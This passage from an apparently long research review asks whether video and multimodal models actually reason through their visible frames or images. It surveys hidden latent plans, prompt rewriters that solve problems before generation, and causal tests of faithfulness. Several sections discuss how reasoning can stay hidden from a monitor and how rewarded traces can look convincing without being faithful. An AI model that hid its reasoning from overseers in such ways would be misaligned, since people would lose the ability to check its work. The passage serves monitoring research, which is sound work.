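Newman and colleagues extended the route by chaining clips, using the last frame of each as the starting picture for the next, up to a depth of three. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, the best of several ordinary clips succeeded 7.3% of the time. Screening early drafts of the clips, which works because the model commits to a route early in denoising, raised this to 16.4%, and adding chaining raised it to 67.3%. On routes of 14 or more moves, chaining raised success only from 2.4% to 14.6%, as errors accumulated from clip to clip.

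The handover frame carries the elf's progress into the next clip, but a separate program selected the ending. Given the positions of the elf, gift and lakes, it rejected endings where the elf had entered a lake and chose the valid one closest to the gift. Some of the reasoning therefore happened in the selection, and the finished video doesn't show the rejected attempts. The chained method could also use up to three times as much computation as screening alone.

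An ordinary frame doesn't contain enough information when the next move depends on earlier ones. In Tian and colleagues' waypoint maze, a ball must visit numbered points in order, but its position doesn't show which ones it has visited. Chaining alone reached 46% on this task, and adding the ball's trail to the frames raised that to 89%.

### Plans that stay out of the clip

Ordinary autoregressive models have a different weakness. They generate early frames without a plan for the rest of the clip and can't revise them later. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind that took the wrong branch in a maze and then had to continue from there. The paper's solution is to plan the whole clip roughly before generating any frame in detail.

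The model arranges its latents in a tree with six levels. The top level covers the clip in a few coarse pieces, each level below divides it more finely, and only the bottom level becomes visible video. The model generates the levels from top to bottom, and the pieces within each level from left to right. The top level gets only five denoising steps and the bottom one 50, so the coarse plan remains noisy and can still be compatible with several routes. Each new piece attends, through a shared cache, to the piece before it on the same level and to the nearby pieces one level up.

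This raised average success on six kinds of puzzle from 34% for the ordinary autoregressive model to 60%, the same as a model that denoised all frames together. On the maze task, success rose from 12% to 78%. Performance also improved as the team added levels, so the coarse plan helps. But viewers never see that plan, and by the time the mouse makes its first turn on screen, the model has already stored a rough version of the rest of the route in the cache. The visible frames are more consistent with each other, and less of the computation needs to pass through them.

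*ProAR* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model predict a goal frame along with each chunk of the clip. The goal frame is a prediction of the clip's last frame. The chunk can attend to the goal frame but not vice versa, so a half-formed movement in the chunk doesn't distort the goal. After finishing the chunk, the model adds it to the history, discards the goal frame and predicts a new one from the longer history.

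On ten tasks from the VBVR benchmark, ProAR averaged 0.801, compared with 0.663 for the ordinary autoregressive model and 0.736 for a model that denoised all frames together. Most of the gain came from the goal frame. With it alone, the model scored 0.786, without the method's other component, a training term that pushes the model's activations to anticipate the next chunk. On three games (mazes, a path-joining puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban), the gain was much smaller, from 51% to 53%. The ordinary autoregressive model already scored far higher than the joint model on these games, with 44% against 3% on Sokoban, though the joint model's scores came from an earlier paper.

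Shen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that in such tasks the generated video is "itself the reasoning process". The goal frame helps because it gives the model a draft of the answer before it generates the steps, and that draft never appears in the clip. But the model predicts each goal frame afresh, so only finished chunks carry progress forward and the goal frames don't act as a hidden memory. A developer could decode the discarded goal frames to see the ending the model predicted at each point.

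### Training on stepwise videos

Another approach changes the training data and keeps the generation method the same. In *OpenCoF*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 17,312 videos that work through problems step by step, including sudokus with the numbers filled in one at a time, geometric constructions, mazes and robot manipulation. They fine-tuned Wan2.2 on these videos and tested it on four outside benchmarks. Scores rose on all four, for example from 3.3 to 7.5 out of 100 on VIPER and from 0.304 to 0.391 out of 1 on Gen-ViRe. But within VIPER, the planning score stayed at 5.3 and the symbolic score at zero.

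Chen and colleagues interpret the gains as better frame-level reasoning. The model may well have learned something useful about these problems, but it still denoises all 81 frames together. So a sudoku clip in which the digits appear one by one can come from a model that determined every digit at once and learned to show them in order. Memento's single clip with notes is the closest test of this kind of training, and it clearly helped only in the maze, where the picture contains part of the state.

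In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues added "visual reasoning tokens", extra positions that exchange information with every part of the video inside the network. These raised the Gen-ViRe score again, to 0.441. The model discards the tokens after its last layer, before it reads out the prediction for the video, so a viewer can't inspect them.

### A ball under a cup

Some states never appear in ordinary footage. The standard example is the shell game, which *MET-Bench* (2025) uses to test hidden-state tracking. A ball goes under one of three cups, someone swaps the cups in pairs, and the player has to say where the ball is. If the cups look identical, the frame after the last swap is the same wherever the ball ended up.

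The order of the swaps matters too. If the ball starts under the left cup, swapping left with middle and then middle with right puts it on the right. The same two swaps in the opposite order put it in the middle. As *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) explains, the swaps are visible but the ball is not shown again, so a tracker has to combine the entire history.

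A chain of clips that passes on only an ordinary last frame therefore can't do better than chance, unless the model marks the right cup, as Memento would. A model with access to all the earlier frames can succeed, but its video may not show where it has placed the ball until someone lifts a cup. A monitor watching the swaps could work out the correct answer, but couldn't tell whether the model was still tracking the ball.

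Recent work on this game has moved towards hidden memory. Earlier systems wrote out the cup's path in text or called an external tool, while the model in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) tracks the ball in its internal state. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) compares this kind of memory with three ways of giving a model past frames, using a robot version of the game. In every failure with past frames, the robot lifted the cup at the block's original location. An internal state that updates as the video arrives kept track of the movement better, but written text is much easier to monitor.

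The most detailed measurements come from *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained video models from scratch to show nine prescribed turns of a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. The camera shows three faces, so 12 of the 24 stickers are hidden at any time and may reappear later. After each turn, a program checked whether all 12 visible stickers had the right colour.

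Generating frames in sequence made the models much more accurate. With about 95 million parameters and a million training videos, the best model that generated one latent frame at a time was correct after 37% of turns. The same design was correct after 25% of turns when it generated chunks of four latent frames, and after less than 1% when it denoised all frames jointly. A sequential model with a billion parameters eventually reached 84%, but no joint model of any size got all nine states right in any of the 100 test clips.

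The puzzle itself is not hard for a neural network. When Guo and colleagues replaced the video with a list of sticker colours, a 2.8-million-parameter model that predicted all the states together got every state right in 99.9% of 20-turn sequences. This seems to conflict with the bouncing-ball results. One possible explanation is that fixed turns can be combined in pairs, and the pairs combined again, whereas each collision has to be worked out before the next. The difficulty here is tracking the state through video. When the team showed all six faces, the sequential model stayed accurate through the whole sequence, while the joint model improved mainly on the early turns. This would be expected if a sequential model uses its finished frames as working memory, provided that they show the full state.

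A realistic picture is also a poor guide to whether the state is right. One model drew a realistic cube early in training but needed about 17 times as much computation to first get all the visible stickers right in the same example. A lower error on held-out videos, measured the same way as in training, didn't reliably identify the better model either. After 1.5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower error than one with 70 million parameters, but it was correct after only 4% of turns, while the smaller model was correct after 41%.

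Guo and colleagues raised accuracy from 31% to 67% by adding an explicit record of the state, about the same accuracy as a video-only model that used 30 times as much computation. Before each latent frame was generated, a small model predicted the sticker colours and fed its predictions for the visible stickers into the video generation. A monitor could read these predictions and compare them with the correct state after each turn, but it would need access to the model's internal outputs, because the predictions are not part of the video.

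## Language models that solve the problem before the video begins

A solution can also enter a clip through the text prompt. Many commercial video services use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt. If that model solves the problem and writes the answer into the new prompt, the solution exists before the first denoising step, and the video generator only has to draw it.

### What the rewriter does

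Video generators work better with detailed prompts than with the short ones people tend to write. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the rewriter for Veo can add a description of the video, camera movements, a transcription and sound effects. The generator receives this longer text instead of the user's prompt. The rewriter's stated purpose is to improve the footage, but if the user asks for a video of someone solving a maths problem, a detailed description of that video will naturally include the solution.

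Outsiders often can't see what the rewriter wrote. Google's service returns the new prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. The 24-word request for a mouse to find its cheese would qualify, but the prompt for the main maze test by Wiedemer and colleagues is several times over the limit. The rewriter is also hard to turn off. Google Cloud documents a switch only for Veo 2, and Runware, which resells access to video models, says that Veo 3 always rewrites. Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, gives researchers no control over any internal rewriter. Alibaba's developer reference for Wan, however, lists rewriting as an option, so researchers can compare the same system with and without it.

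### Sora 2 on written problems

*Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou et al., 2025) tested Sora 2 on ordinary text benchmarks. Both the prompt and the starting image contained the whole problem. For maths problems, the model had to write a solution on a whiteboard and speak the final answer. GPT-4o separately graded the last frame and a transcript of the audio.

Sora 2's spoken answers were correct on 98.9% of the problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and on 92.0% of those from the harder MATH-500. Accuracy fell to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The written answers were usually worse, with 75.7% correct on GSM8K. Tong and colleagues also tried new versions of the maths problems with different numbers, and Sora 2 did about as well on them. It therefore probably had not memorised the answers, but the result would be the same if a language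 model solved the problems before the video was generated.

They then examined the written working in 115 cases where both the spoken and the written answer were correct. The working was completely correct in only 16 of them (13.91%). In 50 cases (43.48%), it was unreadable or its logic was wrong. The other 49 had correct logic with writing errors, lacked the necessary working, or didn't need any.

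If the working contains a real logical error and the answer is still correct, the answer probably didn't come from the steps on screen. But the largest category also includes working too garbled to follow, which could hide a correct derivation. The prompts for several multiple-choice benchmarks also told the model that it didn't need to explain anything, so some of the missing working isn't a failure. The result is discouraging for monitoring either way, because a program that checked each line of the working would have rejected many clips with correct answers and revealed little about where those answers came from.

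### Turning the rewriter off

Tong and colleagues suspected that a rewriter was solving the problems before Sora 2 generated the videos. They couldn't control Sora 2's rewriter, so they ran Wan 2.5 on parts of three benchmarks with its rewriter on and then off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Sora 2's scores for comparison. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MMMU asks university-level questions about images.

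| Benchmark | Answer | Sora 2 | Wan 2.5, rewriter on | Wan 2.5, rewriter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Last frame | 75.7 | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | Spoken | 98.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | Last frame | 69.1 | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | Spoken | 67.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| MMMU | Last frame | 38.3 | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| MMMU | Spoken | 69.2 | 14.0 | 0.0 |

In one example, the problem says that a park has 6 girls and twice as many boys, and asks for the number of children. The rewritten prompt describes a hand writing that there are 6 girls, then that there are 2 × 6 = 12 boys, then that the total is 18, and a voice announcing 18. The language model had already solved the problem, so the generator only had to copy the lines onto a whiteboard. Without the rewriter, the generator produced meaningless or incorrect content.

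Switching the rewriter off removes the solution, but it also removes the description of what the video should look like, and the generator may have needed both. Testing a rewriter that described the hand and the whiteboard but left out the numbers would separate the two effects. Still, the answer in the example almost certainly came from the rewriter, and the scores provide no evidence that Wan's generator can solve such problems alone.

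The conclusion about Sora 2 is much less certain. Tong and colleagues "speculate" that its ability on text problems comes from a rewriter, based on an experiment with another company's model, Wan 2.5. The guess is reasonable because Wan 2.5 with its rewriter scores about as well as Sora 2 on the last frame, but similar scores don't show that the two systems work the same way.

Some developers now deliberately move the reasoning into the rewriter. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Vid-PRE, a rewriter based on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. It receives the first frame and the user's instruction, writes a chain of thought, then writes a short prompt for the generator. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the text, so training required no generated videos. Luo and colleagues report that Vid-PRE substantially improved several generators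 on reasoning tasks.

This design helps monitoring because the reasoning exists as text, but that text also needs testing. When the model writing the training examples couldn't find a valid chain of reasoning for the hardest ones, the team gave it the correct outcome as a hint and asked again. Vid-PRE may therefore have learned partly from justifications of a known answer.

*ReVAgent* (2026), a system for making instructional videos, also uses a separate solver to prepare the solution first. Replacing this solver with fixed reference solutions lowered the score for clarity of reasoning by 57.2%. A clear video seems to depend on a solver that prepares each step for display, since having a good solution in advance wasn't enough.

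### Visual puzzles are harder to explain this way

A rewriter can solve a school maths problem from the prompt alone. The prompt for a maze usually just asks for a path to the goal, so the rewriter could find the route only if it received the picture and could read it.

Veo 3 filled in a 4 × 4 sudoku correctly in two thirds of attempts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the solution probably came from the language model. This assumes that the rewriter could see the picture, since the digits appeared only there. When the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it couldn't reliably solve the maze, robot navigation or symmetry tasks from the picture.

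Gemini did better when the researchers gave it the maze as text, with a symbol for each wall and open cell. In that format it beat Veo 3 on small mazes but fell behind on 9 × 9 ones. Its main difficulty with the small mazes was therefore reading the picture rather than finding a route. A later rewriter with better vision might find the route, which limits how far the check generalises. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in, because they couldn't test the actual rewriter separately.

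Tests by Tong and colleagues provide further evidence, although they don't use it for this purpose. In one puzzle, Sora 2 had to extend three lines, mark which of five points they meet at, and say the answer aloud. The marked point was correct 88% of the time, by majority vote over the frames, but the spoken answer was correct 22% of the time, about as often as a guess. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored between 16% and 22%. If a rewriter had solved the puzzle, it could have put the answer in the voice's script, as Wan's did with the number 18. The generator more likely found the point by drawing the lines.

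Over all 21 puzzles of this kind, the gap was smaller, at 40.2% for the frames and 28.0% for the voice, and the voice did better in a few puzzles. Most of these puzzles also test visual judgement more than multi-step reasoning. Mazes are a closer test of the chain-of-frames hypothesis. Sora 2 solved 20 of 50 square mazes but none of the 100 hexagonal and circular ones. The three language models solved none of the square mazes.

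Researchers who run open models directly can also check whether a language model solved the problem first, because they control the text the generator receives. In Newman and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiments, Wan2.2 usually produced quite different routes from different starting noise. If the prompt had spelled out the route, the clips should have agreed much more. Wang and colleagues decoded early drafts in which a robot takes two routes at once, which also suggests that the generator had not simply received one route to draw.

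However, the open models' record on mazes is mixed. In Tong and colleagues' tests, a smaller version of Wan2.2 and another open model, MOVA, solved no mazes. Veo 3.1 also solved none, so the format of those mazes may have been part of the problem. These results also don't compare the same model with and without a rewriter. Repeating the Wan 2.5 comparison on mazes would do that.

Until then, gaps between commercial and open models are hard to interpret. On the structured puzzles in the benchmark by He and colleagues, the commercial model Seedance 2.0 scored 44.6 out of 100 and the open model Wan2.2 scored 10.4. Seedance may have a better generator, but a rewriter could account for some of the difference.

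### Giving the generator the steps in writing

In *MME-CoF-Pro*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what video generators do with a written solution. They gave seven models 303 tasks, once with the plain instruction and once with the same instruction plus a text hint describing the key reasoning steps. An automatic judge scored reasoning by counting how many of the required steps appeared in the video, and separately rated how consistent the content was from frame to frame.

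The hints raised the average reasoning score for six of the seven models, by between 2.6 and 7.9 percentage points, and lowered it slightly for Kling 2.1. Some models gained much more in the category that includes mazes, with Veo 3.1 up 24.0 points and Sora 2 up 21.9. Video models can evidently use written guidance in a maze, so a correct route in the prompt would probably help. This makes it more important to know whether the rewriter can read the picture.

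A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, though. The hint describes key steps and the score counts key steps, so a model can gain points by drawing what the hint describes. Qi and colleagues themselves think the gains are often superficial. In one of their examples, the hint described how an elf should move, and the model added a second elf that made the movement while the first stayed in place. A judge looking for that movement could find it, even though the scene no longer made sense.

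In Qi and colleagues' averages, consistency fell in five of the seven models, by at most 2.4 points, and rose in the other two, although they write that it fell in all seven. The decline was clearer in tasks about objects that move, collide or hide one another, where consistency fell in every model, by 1.2 to 15.6 points.

More detail didn't reliably help either. In a small follow-up on Frozen Lake, Sora 2 received progressively more hints and generated ten clips at each stage. Its scores were mostly above the 0.23 it achieved without hints, but they rose and fell with no clear trend. A clip can therefore depart from the solution in its prompt, so it isn't a dependable record of the rewriter's reasoning either.

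### What the monitor has to see

A program that monitors the whole system needs the rewritten prompt as well as the user's request and the frames. Suppose the whiteboard in the park problem shows 2 × 6 = 13. If the rewritten prompt has 12, the generator copied it incorrectly. If it has 13, the language model made the mistake and the generator reproduced it. The two clips could look identical, but the developer would have to fix a different model in each case.

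The rewriter can also drop instructions. A user may ask for a video of a robot reaching a shelf without touching the glass in front of it, and the rewriter may leave out the part about the glass. If the robot then touches the glass, a monitor that sees the frames and the user's request can flag the contact, but it needs the rewritten prompt to tell that the generator never received the restriction.

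If the rewriter produces a chain of thought, as Vid-PRE does, the monitor should read that too. Methods for monitoring language models apply to it directly, and it may contain errors or intentions that the final prompt leaves out. But when the rewritten prompt only describes a mouse walking to the cheese, without specifying the turns, the text can't explain the route, and the monitor has to look for the explanation in the video model.

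## Testing whether visual intermediate steps cause the answer

Even when no language model has put the route into the prompt, a video model may compute one in some other way and then generate frames that fit it. Watching the clip can't rule this out, so a researcher has to change a frame and see whether the ending changes too. Researchers first ran such experiments on written reasoning, and several teams have since tried them on models that produce or retrieve images while reasoning.

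### Editing a written step

The basic experiment is to delete, corrupt or edit one step of a finished trace, have the model regenerate everything after it, and compare the new answer with the original. Deletion shows whether the model can reach the same answer without the step, and corruption shows whether damage to the step carries into what follows. An edit can show more because it may imply a specific new answer, which the researcher can check against the one the model gives.

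Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks where it always does. In one of them, a language model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false and then giving a score, which should be the weighted sum of the items. The team changed the rubric, left the student's answer alone and asked for the score again. Over N cases they calculated

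F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F_strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*]

Here m is the model's rubric and y is its score, m\* and y\* are the rubric and score after the edit, and C is the fixed rule that turns a rubric into a score. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. F_ID is the share of cases in which the score matches the rubric, and F_strong is the share in which it matches both before and after the edit. If F_strong is much lower than F_ID, the model's answers often stop matching its intermediate steps once those steps are edited.

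Suppose a rubric has three items worth 2, 3 and 5 points, and the model marks only the 5-point item as false and gives a score of 5. A researcher changes that item to true, so the points now add up to 10. If the model answers 10, its score follows the rubric, at least in this case. If it still answers 5, it probably judged the student's work directly. An answer of 8 would suggest that the rubric influences the score without determining it, or that the model added the points wrongly.

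The 12 language models often failed to follow the edits. On three of the four benchmarks, F_strong was about 20 percentage points below F_ID on average. When the largest model, Qwen3-235B, predicted the output of short programs, its answer agreed with its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time, but it passed the stricter test only 16% of the time. The program was still in its input, so it may have worked out the result again. Models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one, so correcting a model's reasoning may not reliably correct its answer. Most of the gap disappeared when an external tool computed the answer from the steps, so the models probably failed in some cases because they didn't apply the rule.

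### Removing the pictures from ThinkMorph

The nearest equivalent for visual steps comes from models that generate images between passages of text. Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkMorph*, fine-tuned the open model BAGEL to do this, using about 24,000 examples. Given a maze, ThinkMorph describes the layout, draws the maze with a route marked in red, and then writes out and checks the moves. The team also trained a text-only version. On a benchmark of grid mazes, it solved 49%, while the version with images solved 87%. Gu and colleagues conclude that images allow steps that text cannot express.

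Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the deletion test in *Visual-OPSD* by stopping an unmodified ThinkMorph from generating images while it reasoned. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks fell only from 70.6% to 69.9%, and replacing the images with random noise made similarly little difference. On the grid mazes, where the images should matter most, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.3%, or about three mazes out of 120.

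These findings are compatible. Gu and colleagues compared models with different training, while Li and colleagues changed what one trained model could do at test time. ThinkMorph without images still did far better than the version that had trained only on text, so it seems to have learned something from the illustrated examples that it can use without drawing. (The text in the two training sets also differed, which may account for part of the gap.)

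A stable average can hide individual answers that change in both directions, and there are signs that the images do influence what ThinkMorph writes. Li and colleagues gave it a fixed passage of reasoning and compared its predictions for each next token (roughly, each next word) with and without a set of reference images. They measured the difference as

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of token v with and without the images. D is zero if the predictions agree. It averaged 4.64 per token, a large difference, and was highest for words such as directions, objects and numbers. However, the version with images also had extra instructions, one of which announced that the images showed the way to the correct answer. The measurement therefore doesn't isolate the pictures.

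Individual cases support the same conclusion. In one jigsaw puzzle, ThinkMorph chose the wrong piece, drew the puzzle with that piece in place, and then wrote that it fitted seamlessly. In another task, it drew a box around a shark and correctly concluded that the edge of the photo cut off the belly. Li and colleagues compared these answers with those of a retrained model, so we don't know what ThinkMorph itself would have answered without the drawings.

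### Why attention is not causal use

Li and colleagues also looked at attention. The text that follows a generated image attends almost exclusively to that image and largely ignores the original picture, whatever the new image shows. It would be natural to read this as heavy dependence on the image, but attention only describes how one part of the network mixes its inputs. The output of a single attention head is

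o = Σ a_j v_j

where v_j is the information available at position j and a_j is the weight on that position. The weights add up to 1. A large weight on the image affects the answer only if a different image would have supplied different information and the later layers use that difference.

The answer may also be available outside the image. In the jigsaw example, ThinkMorph had chosen its piece in writing before it drew anything, so the later text could attend to the drawing and still repeat the earlier choice. A position with a small attention weight can also supply the fact that decides the answer. Attention weights are useful for choosing where to intervene, but they don't show what the model would have answered with a different image.

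### Noise, wrong pictures and correct pictures

Noise is a rather weak test, because a model may ignore it and rely on the text. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) also tested pictures that looked relevant but were wrong. They gave Qwen models a maze and a second picture. In the useful cases, this was the same maze with a grid and coordinates drawn on it. The table shows the percentage of easy mazes that two of the models solved.

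| Additional picture | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None, text reasoning only | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| Random noise | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| Picture from a different maze | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| Correct grid | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Noise lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's accuracy by 10 points, and a picture from the wrong maze lowered it by 55. The stronger model evidently used the picture's content. It may have correctly solved the maze in the wrong picture, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether its wrong answers matched that maze. ThinkMorph's stable score with noise shows that it doesn't need the images on these benchmarks, but a convincing drawing of a wrong route might still mislead it.

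When a model fails, supplying correct pictures helps show whether it can't use pictures or just draws them poorly. Nano Banana 2, a Google model that also generates images, solved 35% of the easy mazes with text alone, 55% with a grid it drew itself and 85% with a correct grid, so poor drawing was clearly part of its problem. BAGEL, the model ThinkMorph is built on, reached only 15% with a correct grid, so better drawings would not have helped it much.

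Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is usually in understanding pictures rather than generating them. In 36 of 48 comparisons, open models scored no higher with a correct grid than with their own. But many of those models scored zero with either grid, so we can't tell which ability they lacked.

The same study includes a test closer to video, in which the model sees an updated picture of the maze after every move. These pictures show progress through the maze, as intermediate frames do, whereas a grid only makes the maze easier to read. With correct pictures, Nano Banana 2 scored 20%, lower than with text alone.

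The step-by-step protocol also leaked part of the answer, because it asked for exactly as many moves as the shortest solution needed. Zhu and colleagues noticed this when models did surprisingly well with noise in place of the pictures. The open model Show-o2, using pictures it had generated itself, scored 56.6% on easy parking puzzles before they removed the hint and zero afterward. A researcher who saw only the original score could easily have concluded that the pictures were helping.

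### When the crop shows the wrong place

Some vision-language models reason by zooming in on parts of the input picture instead of drawing new pictures. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. It counts a trace as faithful only if it meets two conditions. Causal consistency means that both the text and the pictures in the trace influence the answer. Information sufficiency means that the text alone and the pictures alone each contain enough information to derive the correct answer. Sufficiency is demanding, since a trace that divides the necessary facts between text and pictures would fail it even if the model used both.

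To test causal consistency, the team changed one part of the trace while holding the other fixed:

Textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

Visual effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T]

T is the text, V the crops and A the answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. E is the average over questions, and "do" marks what the researchers changed. GPT-4o inserted small mistakes into the text, and the researchers replaced the crops with other regions of the picture that had almost no overlap with them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of questions about small details in large pictures. The last row shows a model that Liu and colleagues trained to fix the problem.

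| Model | V\* Bench, text | V\* Bench, crop | HR-Bench 4K, text | HR-Bench 4K, crop | HR-Bench 8K, text | HR-Bench 8K, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.1 | −13.3 | −0.8 | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 | −4.5 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Retrained model | −17.8 | −3.7 | −17.8 | −0.6 | −16.9 | −1.7 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, none of the visual effects differs significantly from zero, but I would not rely heavily on the exact ratio between text and crops.

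A mistake in the text is a stronger change than a wrong crop because it may state a wrong answer outright, while the crop only leaves out the right object. The model also still had access to the full picture and anything it had already written about earlier crops. Because the text stayed fixed, the test cannot detect any effect a crop has by changing what the model writes next.

For sufficiency, GPT-4o tried to answer the V\* Bench questions from the crops alone. It succeeded with 59% of DeepEyes' traces and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful. Their remedy uses the reward

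r = r_acc + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. The term r_s is 1 if a separate model can answer from the crops alone and 0 otherwise. The term r_m is higher for smaller crops, and α sets the weight of the product. Without r_m, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the entire picture.

After retraining, the crops were sufficient for 76% of the V\* Bench questions. The visual effect there grew to −3.7 points and became statistically significant, but the effects on the two HR-Bench averages did not. The crops became much more informative, while the answers depended on them only slightly more. Rewarding crops that satisfy a judge can therefore improve how convincing a trace is more than how faithful it is.

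### Models that do depend on their pictures

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image and video generators on visual puzzles whose solutions depend on changes in the picture. In models that alternate images and text, degrading the text did little harm compared with removing the images. Corrupting or replacing an intermediate image could also worsen or change the final answer in predictable ways.

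The form of the answer may explain the contrast with ThinkMorph. ThinkMorph gives its final answer in words, so its text can contain the whole solution. The puzzles in *VBVR-Pro* require a visual result, such as a completed path, and the model can build on each image to reach it.

*Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visual content can affect a model's reasoning other than through the text. The model can insert features from parts of the input picture into its reasoning, for example while it follows one curve through several crossings. Changing the inserted features could change which part of the picture the model selected next, even when the words in between stayed the same, so the visual content itself must have made the difference. But these features come from the input picture, so the result doesn't show that a model can use images it generates in the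 same way.

### Chain-of-Image Generation

Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Image Generation*, tried to make the production of an image itself monitorable. A language model splits the user's prompt into short instructions, and an image model carries them out one at a time:

I_t = edit(I_(t−1), P_t)

Each picture I_t comes from the previous picture and the instruction P_t. A typical sequence starts with grey placeholders and then adds the details of each object.

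Kim and colleagues define readability, which is close to legibility, as each step adding one distinct thing, so that a viewer can tell what the step did. To measure it, they had a vision-language judge look for the requested attribute before and after the relevant step. The score rose from 13 to 89 for colour, from 9 to 75 for texture, and from 60 to 81 for shape. Shape started higher because the placeholders already showed the rough outline.

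One study defines an intermediate step as causally relevant if it makes a visible contribution that lasts until the final picture. To test this, the researchers changed a colour in one instruction, for example from "red bowl" to "blue bowl", and ran the remaining steps. The judge's score for the new colour was 1.4 in the original sequence, 85.3 immediately after the changed step and 89.5 in the final picture.

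The visible stages can help catch errors. In one example, the layout contained five trucks instead of four, and an extra instruction to delete one fixed the count before the model added more detail. But the researchers edited the instruction rather than the picture, so they tested the whole chain from text to image. The system is also meant to preserve everything the current instruction doesn't mention, so a blue bowl should stay blue.

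Lasting until the end is also different from contributing to an answer. If a mouse puts on a hat halfway through a maze clip, the hat may still be there in the last frame without having affected the route. Conversely, if someone draws a line to solve a geometry problem and then erases it, the line would fail this definition even if the solution depended on it.

### A maze test for video models

The same logic can be used to test video models directly. A model is prompted to show a mouse leaving a maze by either of two exits without turning back. At a junction, the left corridor leads only to exit A, and the right corridor, which is equally long, leads only to exit B. In a clip where the mouse goes left, a researcher moves it to the right corridor in a middle frame, holds that frame fixed and regenerates the rest. Given this edit, the mouse should now leave by exit B.

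A model such as Wan denoises all frames together, so the researcher has to regenerate the frames before the edit too, or the clip will still show the mouse turning left. The edit would have to cover a whole four-frame slice of Wan's compressed video, such as frames 38 to 41 of 81. At every denoising step, the researcher would overwrite this slice with the edited version plus the amount of noise appropriate to that step. The other slices would start from the same random noise as in the original clip. Since that noise largely determines the route, the experiment would test whether the edit can change the route even when the starting noise favors the original one.

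A model that generates frames in sequence can't revise earlier ones, so the edit should come just as the mouse leaves the junction, when a step right is as natural as a step left. The researcher also has to recompute any stored activations from the edited frame, because the old ones may still contain the left-hand route.

A simple score is

R = P(B | edited frame) − P(B | original frame)

where P(B | …) is the share of clips that end at exit B when the researcher holds that frame fixed. Suppose that 4 of 100 clips end at B with the original frame.

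If 90 of 100 clips end at B with the edited frame, R is 0.86. The frame then strongly influences the ending, as expected under the chain-of-frames hypothesis. But the edited frame was fixed from the start, unlike the middle frames in ordinary joint denoising, so the result would show that the model can use a settled frame, not that it normally finds its route that way. Continuity of motion could also produce this result, because a mouse already in one corridor will tend to stay there.

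A harder version of the test would rule out continuity as an explanation. The mouse could carry a coloured key towards two doors and have to use the door of the same colour. Changing the key from red to blue in the middle frame would then change which door is correct without moving the mouse.

Now suppose that only 6 clips end at B, so R is 0.02, and the mouse appears briefly in the right corridor before returning to the left one. The model would be overriding the edit, and the starting noise, the maze picture or the prompt would be determining the route. The middle frame would still show where the mouse was, but it would not explain why the clip ended at A.

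A mixed result is harder to interpret. For example, 45 clips might end at B and 15 at A, while in the other 40 the mouse splits in two or walks through a wall. R would then be 0.41, which might mean that the frame partly influences the answer or that the edit disrupted the model's generation.

Several controls would help to tell these apart:

- **Edit size.** The researcher moves the mouse by the same distance within the left corridor, which should leave the ending at A. If many of these clips also break down, the damage comes from editing and not from the new position.
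- **Unnatural inputs.** A pasted mouse may have odd edges or shadows. A frame from another clip of the same maze, in which the mouse really did go right, avoids this. The unedited frame should go through the same decoding and encoding as the edited one.
- **Information in other frames.** Restarting from a partly denoised draft would leave traces of the old route in the other frames. Even from pure noise, a single fixed frame may be too easy to override, since the model can repair a noisy frame from its neighbours. The researcher should therefore also try fixing a longer stretch.
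- **A preference for one exit.** Half the tests should start with clips that went right and move the mouse left.

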